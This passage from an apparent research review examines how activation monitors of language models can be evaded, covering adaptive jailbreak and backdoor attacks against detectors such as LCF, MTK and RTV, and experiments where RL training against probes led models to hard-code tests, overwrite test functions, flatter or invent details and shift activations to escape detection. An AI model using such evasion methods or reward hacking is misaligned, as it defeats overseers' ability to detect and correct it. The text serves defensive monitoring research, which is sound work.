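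Fewer harmful patterns can evade a monitor that reads many layers. Suppose a monitor checks 32 layers, and each check lets through half of all harmful patterns. If the checks were independent, one harmful pattern in 4.3 billion would pass them all. If they formed eight independent groups of four, and the checks within each group always agreed, one in 256 would pass. If all 32 always agreed, one in two would. Because each layer builds on the last, checks on 32 real layers amount to far fewer than 32 independent checks. These figures also assume that patterns are tried at random, whereas optimisation builds on partial successes. A change that lowers the score at one layer will often lower it at the next, though it could also cause a new anomaly at a later layer.

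Some scores give a search little guidance. The Mahalanobis distance changes smoothly, so its gradient shows which small changes would lower it. MTK's ranks change only when one reference prompt overtakes another, so most small changes leave them the same. This hinders methods that need gradients, but reinforcement learning, which Wong and colleagues used, needs only the scores. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning against learned probes, a simple Gaussian anomaly detector could not reliably flag the harmful activations, even though the training had not targeted it.

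### The price of a normal score

Evasion involves a tradeoff if lowering the score also weakens the harm or damages the model's other abilities. In a simplified case, where the score rises along one direction and the harm depends on another, the tradeoff depends on the angle θ between them. To lower the score by a given amount without changing the harm, an activation must move 1/sin θ times as far as it would if the harm were free to change.

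| Angle between score and harm | Distance, compared with lowering the score alone |
|---|---|
| 83° | 1.01 times |
| 30° | 2 times |
| 5° | 11.5 times |
| 0° | Impossible |

A longer move is more likely to disturb something else the model needs. But in 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the extra distance is negligible by default. Even if the harm depended on 1,000 unrelated directions, a typical score would need a move only about 15% longer. In this simplified picture, evasion becomes hard only if the score measures something the harm depends on, and a builder who fits a statistic to normal data alone has no direct way to arrange that. Real scores and behaviours also respond nonlinearly to changes in activations, which could make evasion considerably harder.

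The loss in performance from evading a detector matters more to some adversaries than to others. A saboteur might accept a model that has become worse at everything else, but a training process that also rewards good work would tend not to produce one. Only tests against an adversary who knows the detector can measure this loss.

### Tramèr's theorem

Adversarial examples are images that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier err. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect these images than to classify them correctly. Many researchers had expected detection to be much easier.

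Suppose a detector either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at size *e* if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance *e*, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. From this detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at size *e*/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, return that label.
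2. If it rejects the image, search everything within *e*/2 of the altered image for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the original is one and lies within *e*/2 of the altered image. If the search finds a different image first, that image is also within *e*/2 of the altered one, so it is at most *e* from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect four errors can correct two.

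The classifier is too slow to be practical, because it has to search a very high-dimensional space. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A claim of robust detection at size *e* should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at *e*/2. A second theorem proves the reverse, that a robust classifier at *e*/2 implies a slow robust detector at *e*.

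Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, many of which ran a standard statistical test on a network's features. The results reported for twelve of them implied classifiers far better than the best then known. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on images altered by up to 1.45 units, where the best classifier managed 30%. Another supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the developers had tried only attacks that did not adapt to the detector. For systems whose robustness had been proved mathematically, the figures fitted the theorem closely, with 37% for detection at one size of change and 39% for classification at half that size.

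The theorem doesn't prove that a detector must fail. It makes strong robustness from a simple statistic implausible until someone has tested it adaptively.

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks if we can suitably measure how much a prompt has changed, such as by counting edited words. Suppose a model refuses a plain harmful request without triggering the monitor, and that for every version within ten edits, either the model refuses or the monitor raises an alarm. Then a slow procedure could refuse every version within five edits without raising any alarms itself. For each flagged prompt, it would find a nearby prompt that raises no alarm and respond as the model does to that one.

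The proof requires the measure of change to obey the triangle inequality (going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B), which looser measures of similarity may violate. The definition of robustness also favors the detector, because rejecting a slightly altered input always counts as a success, even if the alteration is a harmless typo. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) corrects for this by penalizing rejection most when the change is tiny and not at all when the change reaches size *e*.

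The theorem doesn't cover a model whose weights change. Its proof assumes the detector is one fixed function, evaluated at nearby inputs. Training changes how the model turns text into activations, so the same text can raise an alarm before training and get a normal score afterwards. Measuring the distance between the old and new weights wouldn't solve the problem. That distance is a poor guide to behaviour, since a rotated model can have very different weights and identical outputs, and training usually has no fixed limit on how far the weights may move. The game that Christiano and colleagues analyse is closer to this situation, and there the answer depends on the kind of function.

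### What is proved and what needs testing

Only the first premise is proved for coarse summaries in general. The second is true for some artificial functions and false for others, so for a language model it needs testing for each score and each kind of harm. The experiments on sensitive directions make an overlap likely for crude scores such as a full Mahalanobis distance, but none of them tested for one. The third and fourth premises are also empirical, though Tramèr's theorem gives some support to the third when the adversary alters inputs.

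| Premise | Status | Evidence against it for a particular monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Many patterns share a score | Proved | None possible |
| Some normal-looking patterns are harmful | Empirical | The harm disappears whenever the score returns to normal |
| Optimisation can find them | Empirical, and depends on what the adversary can change | Strong searches with full knowledge of the monitor keep failing |
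| Evasion costs little | Empirical | Successful evasions lose much of the harm or of the model's ability |

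## Tests against an adversary who knows the detector

Most tests of monitors use attacks that existed before the monitor did. *MechAudit-40* (2026), for example, tests 40 attack mechanisms against a detector that combines a learned classifier and a Mahalanobis distance, and it assumes that adversaries don't adapt to the detector. Such a test shows how many kinds of attack a detector can handle, but not what happens when someone optimises against it, because nobody designed those attacks to keep the detector's score low.

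An adversary who knows the detector can sometimes evade it completely. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered small photographs so heavily that five volunteers could recognise only about 9% of them, while an image classifier still gave the original labels with near-total confidence. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's activations flagged every altered image, at a false-positive rate of 5%. When the adversary also tried to keep this distance low, the detector flagged none, and at least 99% of the images still kept their labels. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to separate data, also flagged none, so keeping the fitted mean and covariance matrix secret would not have helped.

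### What a sound test needs

The adversary should target the detector that the developer will deploy. An attack on a different detector shows only how well evasion carries over to the deployed one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for instance, proposes a new kind of detector but trains its hidden backdoor against a set of Mahalanobis distances. The new detector might do worse against a backdoor trained to evade it.

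A test should also vary the pressure to evade the detector, because too little makes a weak detector look strong and too much can ruin the attack. Under the heaviest pressure in Borji's test, only 11% of the images kept their labels, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. A tester who tried only that setting would conclude that evasion ruins the attack, although much lighter pressure evaded the detector and left the attack almost as effective.

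Harm and detection have to be measured together. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked a detector that looks for two learned concepts in a model's activations, one for toxic requests and one for jailbreaks. In one preliminary version of their attack, all 100 prompts escaped detection, but none produced a harmful answer. In another, which only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, the detector caught nearly every prompt, and about 6% escaped detection and produced a harmful answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) avoids counting harmless evasions as successes by including only attacks that leave a working backdoor.

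The tester should check the false-positive rate on fresh data too, because a detector that flags nearly everything is hard to evade. One of Borji's detectors flagged 77% of new normal images because its threshold was set on the same images used to compute its covariance matrix. This high false-positive rate made it seem to resist the adversary.

The hardest part of these tests is telling whether an attack failed because the detector is robust or because the search was poor. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports one test in which an adversary tried to lower a learned detector's score on 20 jailbreak prompts. The average needed to fall below zero but fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still caught every prompt. However, the adversary could make only small changes, so the test provides little evidence of how the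 detector would perform against a stronger search.

A failed attack can give a misleading impression that a detector is robust. JBShield's developers reported that no adaptive attack of the type they tried succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, but Derya and Sunar's final attack reached a 53% success rate on the same model.

To reduce this risk, a tester can confirm that the same kind of search defeats a detector known to be weak, and can increase the search effort until the result stops changing. The tests of LCF and MTK, described below, include weaker detectors for comparison, but neither shows that more search effort would not change the result.

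### Backdoors trained to keep the score low

LCF combines the size of the model's step at every layer into one anomaly score. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* tests it against an adversary who trains a backdoor into Llama-3-8B while also penalising LCF's score. The backdoor makes the model insult the user, and the researchers tried triggering it with a single inserted word, a phrase that sets a context, and an instruction. They also scored the resulting models with a version of LCF that reads only one layer, near the end of the model.

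The table gives the percentage of attacks that got through.

| Pressure | Word: all layers | Word: one layer | Phrase: all layers | Phrase: one layer | Instruction: all layers | Instruction: one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mild | 0.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 15.5 | 97.0 | 2.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Strong | 16.5 | 90.0 | 4.0 | 97.0 | 76.5 | 100.0 |

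Under mild pressure, LCF missed nothing. But each test used about 200 prompts, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The instruction trigger shows why a detector should be tested at several levels of pressure. The detector missed none of its cases under medium pressure, the best result of the three triggers, but missed far more of them than of the others under strong pressure. Results for the other two triggers barely changed between medium and strong pressure. The paper suggests that they had reached a ceiling, because more pressure would stop the backdoor from working. But the instruction trigger had looked just as stable one setting earlier, and the researchers did not test anything stronger.

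The backdoors also showed no sign of being close to failing in the single-layer tests. If the single-layer figures count only prompts that produced the insult, as the paper's figures without a monitor do, the backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time under the strongest pressure.

According to the paper's description, the adversary penalised only the all-layer score. The single-layer version therefore failed even though the adversary did not target it, so hiding which layer it read would not have protected it. The test may also understate what an informed adversary could do to LCF itself, because the adversary's copy of the monitor differed from the one a developer would use. The adversary fitted its copy to the original model, while a developer would fit LCF to the finished, backdoored one.

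The test covered one model and one behaviour. It left out backdoors that make Llama refuse harmless requests, although LCF had missed 30% of attacks on one model with such a backdoor even when nothing was trying to evade it. It also left out jailbreaks and hidden instructions designed to evade LCF, which are the attacks a user could attempt.

Detectors that use simpler distances may do worse. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector caught nearly all of a language model's evasive answers at first, but none after the model's training also targeted the distance.

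### Prompts designed to evade the monitor

Adaptive tests of jailbreak detectors let the adversary change only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK, which ranks harmless and malicious reference prompts by their closeness to the new prompt at each layer. They also tested four other detectors, each against an attack aimed at its own score:

- HiddenDetect compares activations at several layers with a direction linked to refusals.
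- SaP learns a boundary around safe activations at one layer.
- HSF is a probe on the last layer.
- GradSafe reads gradients (how the model's weights would change in training) and not activations.

None of the four is a Mahalanobis distance or another anomaly detector. All five detectors had thresholds that targeted a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Llama 2 7B: attacks that produced harm | Recall | Harmful and undetected | Vicuna 7B: attacks that produced harm | Recall | Harmful and undetected |
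|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 78% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 62% | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 48% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 50% | 81% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 72% | 76% | 17% | 88% | 85% | 13% |

The paper's headline recall of 85% under adaptive attack is for Vicuna. On Llama 2, MTK's recall fell from 93–95% to 76% when the same type of jailbreak was adapted to evade it, so the share of missed attacks rose from 5–7% to 24%.

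Zhang and colleagues calculated the "harmful and undetected" columns by multiplying the share of attacks that produced harm by the share that MTK missed. On Llama 2, that is 0.72 × 0.24, or about 17%. This is correct if successful and failed attacks are equally easy to detect, or if the recall figure covers only successful ones. Otherwise, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 24%, depending on how many of the missed attacks succeeded. MTK's advantage doesn't depend on this assumption. On Llama 2, its highest possible share, 24%, is below the lowest possible share for any of the other four detectors, 39% for HSF.

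A bigger doubt is whether the search was strong enough to find attacks that evade MTK. Because MTK's ranks give an adversary no gradient to follow, Zhang and colleagues tried three substitute objectives, all based on distances to the reference prompts, at nine strengths each. In the 27 resulting tests on Llama 2, the calculated share of attacks that were both harmful and undetected never exceeded 19%. But the substitutes may have tracked the ranks poorly, and Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks might succeed.

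The average recall over those 27 tests was also 85%, but this overstates the detector's performance. In seven of the tests, MTK flagged every prompt, but no more than 5% of attacks produced a harmful answer. Without those seven, the average is 80%.

### The rebuilt JBShield detector

JBShield raises an alarm only if both of its concept scores are high. In Derya and Sunar's strongest test of JBShield's original configuration, the search produced a candidate prompt for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 53.4% of the candidates (47 prompts) were harmful and undetected. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every candidate, so these 47 escaped detection because their toxicity scores were too low. When Derya and Sunar refitted JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind, the attack still succeeded in 44 to 64% of cases.

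They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). At each of three layers, they computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. RTV measures how closely the activations of the last five tokens align with these directions, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 numbers. It compares this fingerprint with two sets of reference prompts, one harmless and one harmful, and its score is

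*M* = min(*d*₊, *d*₋)

where *d*₊ and *d*₋ are the Mahalanobis distances from the harmless and harmful averages. RTV flags only prompts that are far from both. It lets a plain harmful request through, on the assumption that the model will refuse it. RTV therefore needs labelled harmful prompts but no examples of jailbreaks.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had produced against JBShield. When the rate was 1%, it caught 81% of them. However, those prompts were not aimed at RTV, and their unusual fingerprints had inspired RTV's design.

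RTV did also face an informed adversary, who knew the fingerprint, the fitted statistics and the threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. There are three reasons to doubt that 7% is close to the worst case:

- The formula printed for the adversary's goal rewards a larger distance from the harmless prompts, although the text says that the aim was to get closer to them. If the code matches the formula, the adversary was partly working against itself.
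- The average search took 515 of the 600 steps allowed, so many searches probably ran out of steps. A larger limit might have produced more successes.
- An ordinary attack got past RTV more often. RTV caught only 58% of jailbreaks from PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in natural language. The 42% it missed may include prompts that the model refused, but an adversary with full knowledge should do at least as well as one who simply uses PAIR.

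Derya and Sunar attribute the low figure to a conflict between the adversary's goals, because they expect weakening refusal to make the fingerprint look less harmless. Their plots don't clearly support this. The jailbreak prompts lie between the harmful and harmless ones, so moving them further from the harmful prompts could also bring them closer to the harmless ones.

### The measured cost of evasion

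Borji's adversary gave up almost nothing to evade the detector, possibly because its two goals were compatible. It wanted the classifier to keep the original label, and activations close to the normal ones for a class tend to produce that label. Misconduct by a language model may require activations that differ more from normal ones, which would make evasion harder. Images are also easier to change than prompts because pixels, unlike words, can vary by tiny amounts.

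The tests of MTK show the clearest tradeoff in a language model between evading detection and causing harm. In one series on Llama 2, stronger pressure to evade MTK cut its recall from 80% to 29%, but the share of attacks that produced harm also fell, from 62% to 21%. The calculated share of attacks that were both harmful and undetected never exceeded 18%.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2026) found that adversaries can defeat both probes and anomaly detectors, although evasion made the model worse at the complex task of writing database queries. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) also reports that attacks lost some of their intended effect when they kept an internal statistic normal, but leaves open whether a better attack could avoid this loss.

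The LCF test provides no comparable figure because it did not measure whether the backdoored models became worse at ordinary work. For RTV, the main measured burden on the attacker is extra computing. This is a weaker barrier than making the attack less harmful, since an adversary with enough money can buy more search.

### Layers, correlations or ranks

LCF, MTK and RTV all combine several layers, and all did better than the detectors tested alongside them. The comparison between the two versions of LCF is the best evidence that reading more layers helps, because both scored the same models. Under medium pressure, the all-layer version missed 0 to 15.5% of attacks, while the single-layer version missed 35 to 98.5%.

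Monitoring more layers does not by itself prevent evasion. HiddenDetect uses several layers and detected almost nothing when the adversary knew the detector. Borji fitted Mahalanobis detectors to two layers of the image classifier, and an adversary who targeted both evaded them completely. LCF uses all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and missed 76.5% of attacks with the instruction trigger.

Correlations between layers could explain part of LCF's advantage. If the steps at two layers normally rise and fall together, an adversary who lowers only one of them creates a new anomaly. But the researchers did not test a version that read every layer and ignored the correlations, so we can't separate the effect of the correlations from that of the extra layers. Derya and Sunar varied the number of layers in RTV, and its detection rate rose from 97.6% with the best single layer to 100% with three. They used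 the prompts aimed at JBShield for that comparison, so it doesn't show how RTV performs against an adversary who knows how RTV works.

The evidence for neighbour ranks is weaker still. MTK differs from the four detectors tested alongside it in that it uses ranks, reads every layer and compares each prompt with 1,600 references. Testing a version of MTK that used distances instead of ranks would show whether the ranks matter. Even if they do, they might only be harder to optimise against, and a better search could remove that advantage. Comparing an input with its neighbours can also fail before the adversary adapts. One of Borji's detectors used this method and flagged none of the altered images.

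LCF was also tested against a different adversary, one who could retrain the model, while the adversary for MTK and RTV could only change the prompt. A miss rate of 16.5% against retraining may be a better result than 15% against prompt changes, so these figures can't be used to rank the three detectors.

All three language models in these tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. The target false-positive rates were also high, at 5% for MTK and RTV and 10% for LCF. A large public service would need a rate of 1% or less, at which each detector would accept a wider range of scores and so give the adversary more room. None of the three detectors was tested against an informed adversary at such a threshold.

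## What training against a monitor teaches a model

Training can also push a model toward evading a monitor, even without an adversary. The experiments described here trained models against learned probes or against language models that judge text. None used an aggregate statistic as the monitor, so applying their results to distances or spectra is an inference.

### How a monitor becomes a target

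Most of these experiments use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same problem. Training then raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it.

Wong and colleagues trained a small model on coding problems this way. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests. The model could also get the 3 points by overwriting the function that ran the tests. When a monitor flagged an answer, the researchers either subtracted points, normally 3 (a penalty), or left the answer out of the update (screening).

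Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one problem, of which four are correct, six are wrong and six are cheats. The monitor flags four of the six cheats. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group average.

| | No monitor | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (4) | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Cheat, not flagged (2) | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Cheat, flagged (4) | +1.1 | −1.1 | No effect |
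| Wrong (6) | −1.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

An undetected cheat scores exactly as well as a correct answer in every column. The penalty increases its advantage over the average answer, because flagged cheats pull the average down. Training therefore favours honest work and undetected cheating equally, and the model tends towards whichever it can produce more often. Screening takes no points from any answer, but it also leaves only the cheats that the monitor missed.

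A penalty can lower the average score in two ways, which Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate mathematically. In a simple version, a model writes text A with probability *p* and text B otherwise, and the monitor gives them scores *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ. A small training step changes the average score by about

Δ*p* × (*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ) + [*p* × Δ*s*ᴬ + (1 − *p*) × Δ*s*ᴮ]

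The part before the bracket is the effect of writing different text. The bracket is representation drift, where the same text gets a different score. If training treats each answer's score as a fixed number, it directly optimizes only the choice of text. If it also differentiates through the score, calculating how each weight affects the activations the probe reads, it directly optimizes the drift too. The models that evaded fixed probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* were trained in this second way.

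### The Obfuscation Atlas

In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues gave models programming tasks with one visible test and rewarded them for passing it. One task asks for the sum of the cubes of the first *n* odd numbers, and its test expects 28 when *n* is 2, so a function that always returns 28 passes. Held-out tests, which didn't affect the reward, showed whether the code worked. The cheating arose as a shortcut to an ordinary goal, passing a test, whereas earlier studies had rewarded harmful output directly.

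The monitor was a linear probe for deception that was not trained on the coding task. To train it, the researchers took true and false statements, added a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and recorded the activation at that word. Before reinforcement learning, the probe separated honest from hard-coded solutions well. The researchers then added its score to the reward as a penalty, along with KL regularisation, which penalises the model more as its output probabilities move further from the original model's.

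Training could end in four ways, which the researchers told apart by running the probe on both the trained model and the original one.

| Outcome | What the model writes | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A working solution | Low | Low |
| Openly deceptive | A hard-coded answer | High | High |
| Deceptive, altered outputs | A hard-coded answer with text that lowers the score | Low | Low |
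| Deceptive, altered activations | A plain hard-coded answer | Low | High |

Honest models and those with altered outputs give the same pair of readings, so only the held-out tests distinguish them.

Training changed the models' activations with or without the penalty. In the runs without it, the loss of detection was decay rather than evasion. When the probe was part of the reward, the models' outputs changed too. One Gemma model defended its hard-coding as common practice, and another surrounded the code with praise for its own answer.

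A Llama model instead admitted that its function was a hack written to pass a single test. Its code was no more useful, but a reader would not have been deceived. A deception probe penalises lying about a shortcut, not taking one, so a model can avoid the penalty by admitting the shortcut.

Honest outcomes became more common as the researchers increased the penalty and the KL regularisation. With a KL strength of 0.1, training with the probes reliably produced honest models. When both were high enough, the models performed about as well as models trained without the incentive to hard-code. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that lie detectors similarly reduced deception when recall was high, KL regularisation was strong and the model learned from answers it had not just written itself. KL regularisation may help because the original model would rarely write the disguises, so writing them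 incurs a large KL penalty.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* states in its conference abstract that strong settings "reliably yield" honest models, but in the abstract on the research institute FAR.AI's website, only that they "can". The weaker wording is safer for other tasks because the result comes from one coding environment.

### Three tasks and ten runs each

Wong and colleagues built three tasks in which the model Qwen3-4B learned to cheat without being prompted to. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

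| Task | How the model cheats | Reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Overwrites the tests | The same as for a correct solution |
| Medical questions | Agrees with a patient's wrong suggestion | Half the reward for a correct answer |
| Short biographies | Invents details | Detail counts double, but false claims lower the accuracy score |

On the medical and biography tasks, the model cheated even though honest answers could have earned more reward, presumably because agreeing and making things up are easier than knowing the answer.

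Without a monitor, all ten coding runs ended in cheating. After the researchers added a penalty based on a probe trained on general examples of deception, most runs still ended in cheating. The models used semantic evasion first and representation evasion later, and they finished slightly worse at solving problems than before training.

A probe trained on the coding task itself did better. The researchers trained it on cheating answers from three unmonitored runs, then used it in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones.

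| Probe and runs | Average drift | 95% confidence interval | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deception probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 | Most runs |
| Task-specific probe, same three seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 | No runs |
| Task-specific probe, seven new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 | Suppressed |

The last row is the most useful to a developer. The probe kept cheating low, but its scores drifted at least as much as the general probe's. So suppressing a behaviour doesn't prove that the monitor still works. The first three seeds avoided this problem only because the probe had been trained on unmonitored versions of the same runs, and few developers could afford to do a large training run twice.

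### Random and systematic errors

To find out how much a monitor's accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict except in a random 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy at both suppressing cheating and preserving performance.

A model can learn to exploit a monitor's errors only if they follow a pattern. A monitor that misses a random 10% of cheats will also miss 10% of any new kind of cheat. A monitor that misses every cheat accompanied by a long explanation might also miss 10% at first, but it would miss all of them once the model always added a long explanation. The language model judges had weaknesses like this. When a judge's verdict was part of the reward, the share of cheats with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

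The accuracy of a random monitor still matters, because it determines whether cheating pays. Suppose the monitor is 90% accurate and the penalty is 3 points. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them 90% of the time:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for code that compiles. It also has about a 35% chance of earning 3 more, the average solve rate when cheating took off, and a 10% chance of a false alarm:

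0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Trying has the higher expected reward. The same calculation shows how real monitors compared before training had any effect on them. Wong and colleagues calculated only the first row below. The other rows apply their method to the recall and false-positive rates they report for the real monitors, or to the rates implied by the simulated monitor's accuracy.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Expected reward for cheating | Expected reward for trying |
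|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| General deception probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Cheating brought more reward under the general probe from the start, so part of the probe's failure was due to low recall rather than evasion. The comparison between the judge and the 70% random monitor is better evidence that systematic errors matter. By this calculation, cheating and trying were almost equally attractive under the judge, while cheating was clearly more attractive under the random monitor, yet the random monitor did at least as well in training.

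For a penalty of *c* points, trying pays better than cheating when

*c* × (recall − false-positive rate) > 3 × (1 − solve rate)

With a penalty of 3, recall must exceed the false-positive rate by more than the share of problems the model fails to solve. The model starts at a solve rate of 20%, where the gap must be more than 80 percentage points. At a solve rate of 49%, it must be more than 51 points.

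*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar comparison on tasks with no monitor. In one task, a small model judges whether a program is correct. The model always gets *b* points for calling it correct, because tests cannot prove a program correct. It gets *r* points for calling it buggy, but only if it supplies an input that exposes the bug, which it does with probability *p*. For a buggy program, the model should stay honest if *p* × *r* is greater than *b*. In seven settings, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing.

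Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. On a logic task with *p* × *r* at 95% of *b*, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the model got better at supplying proof. In a comparison, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improvement brought no extra reward. Honesty collapsed in all four of those runs. But when the reward for finding bugs was generous, with *p* × *r* at three times *b*, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. A developer would therefore have to update the calculation as the model's skill and the monitor's accuracy change.

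### Changes that helped

A heavier penalty reduces the reward for cheating, but it also makes the monitor a larger part of what the model learns from. Across Wong and colleagues' settings, models cheated less in runs where the monitor made up more of the reward (a correlation of −0.65), but they had somewhat more negative drift (−0.24). A penalty half the normal size did not reduce cheating. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended in useless answers.

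Screening with a probe produced no drift. However, models still cheated in ways the probe missed, and in four of ten runs they learned to cheat even when screening used the true labels. Those labels covered only successful cheats, so training kept answers that overwrote the tests but still failed, as well as answers that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem. As a result, the model kept overwriting tests during training. Fel and colleagues found a similar weakness on a number puzzle whose answer was in a forbidden file. Dropping every attempt that opened the file prevented cheating in only one of three runs.

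*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempted shortcut as cheating whether or not it works. Its learned probe reads a coding agent's activations as the agent writes. Used as a strong penalty during GRPO, the probe cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and it remained accurate as the model changed. This result shows that evasion is not inevitable. The probe had a large advantage over a general deception probe because it learned from 173,561 labelled sessions on the same kind of task.

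Easier problems also helped. All unmonitored runs ended in cheating when the model initially solved 20% of the problems, but only 60% did when it initially solved 49%. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating. A higher solve rate gives the model more honest successes to learn from and raises the average reward that a cheating attempt has to beat.

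Wong and colleagues then applied these changes to the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds and replaced the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used screening with the probes and made a more capable model the judge. On medical questions, cheating fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained with no incentive to cheat. On biographies, the judge cut cheating by 86 points, while the probe cut it by only 9. The biography probe caught 68% of invented answers in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

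The lower threshold raised the medical probe's recall from 18% to 75%, but also its false-positive rate from 10% to 48%. A developer can accept far more false alarms when screening during training than in a public service, because each one means discarding only one practice answer.

### Can a reward penalty change how a model encodes cheating?

Taufeeque and colleagues and Wong and colleagues disagree about whether an ordinary reward penalty can cause representation evasion. Taufeeque and colleagues find that it only encourages models to write different text. They also argue mathematically that policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, should have this effect. These methods make high-reward answers more likely, and at any given point in training the same text always gets the same score. Training therefore has no direct way to reward a new encoding of that text.

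Wong and colleagues conclude that a reward penalty is enough to cause drift. As described earlier, the drift was concentrated around the probe's layer. They also found that screening produced no drift and that heavier penalties went with more of it. If the drift were accidental, there would be no obvious reason for it to follow the penalty so closely.

The mathematical argument also allows for an indirect effect. The same weights produce both the text and the activations, so a training step that makes low-scoring answers more likely can change how the model encodes other answers. These changes might add up over hundreds of steps. The studies also used different models and probes, and Wong and colleagues set KL regularisation at 0.001, far weaker than the 0.1 that reliably produced honest models in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The two values may not be strictly comparable across training setups,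 but weaker regularisation would let the model drift further.

Fel and colleagues directly compared the two ways of using a score. They applied the original probes to the trained models' activations on a fixed set of texts, so changes in the models' writing could not affect the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on cheating cases and the accuracy on honest cases, so guessing scores 0.5.

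| | Cheating probe (balanced accuracy) | Harmfulness probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| After training through the score | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| After training with the score as a reward only | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| After training with no penalty for harm | – | 0.87 |

The range of 0.87 to 0.90 includes runs in which a separate, frozen model read the text and supplied the score. In those runs, the trained model could not lower its penalty by changing its own activations, yet its original probe still lost about a tenth of its accuracy. So a loss of that size can be a side effect of ordinary learning, as Taufeeque and colleagues argue. Training through the score did far more damage. A developer who wants to keep a probe useful should therefore use its score only as a reward, and still check for drift.

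Probes decay by widely varying amounts when training includes no penalty. The harmfulness probe in the table did not decay in its control run. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a linear probe fitted before training could still read the truth from a model that had learned to bluff. By contrast, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that the directions probes learned changed greatly after GRPO. The average cosine between old and new directions was 0.44, or about 64 degrees.

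A probe can still work after the direction between average harmful and harmless activations has turned by a large angle. In one of Fel and colleagues' runs, that direction turned by about 50 degrees, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. Depth may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the features of a sparse autoencoder and found gradual changes, the largest of which rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. An early or middle layer might therefore be a more stable place for a monitor, if it carries the signal.

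### What would carry over to aggregate statistics

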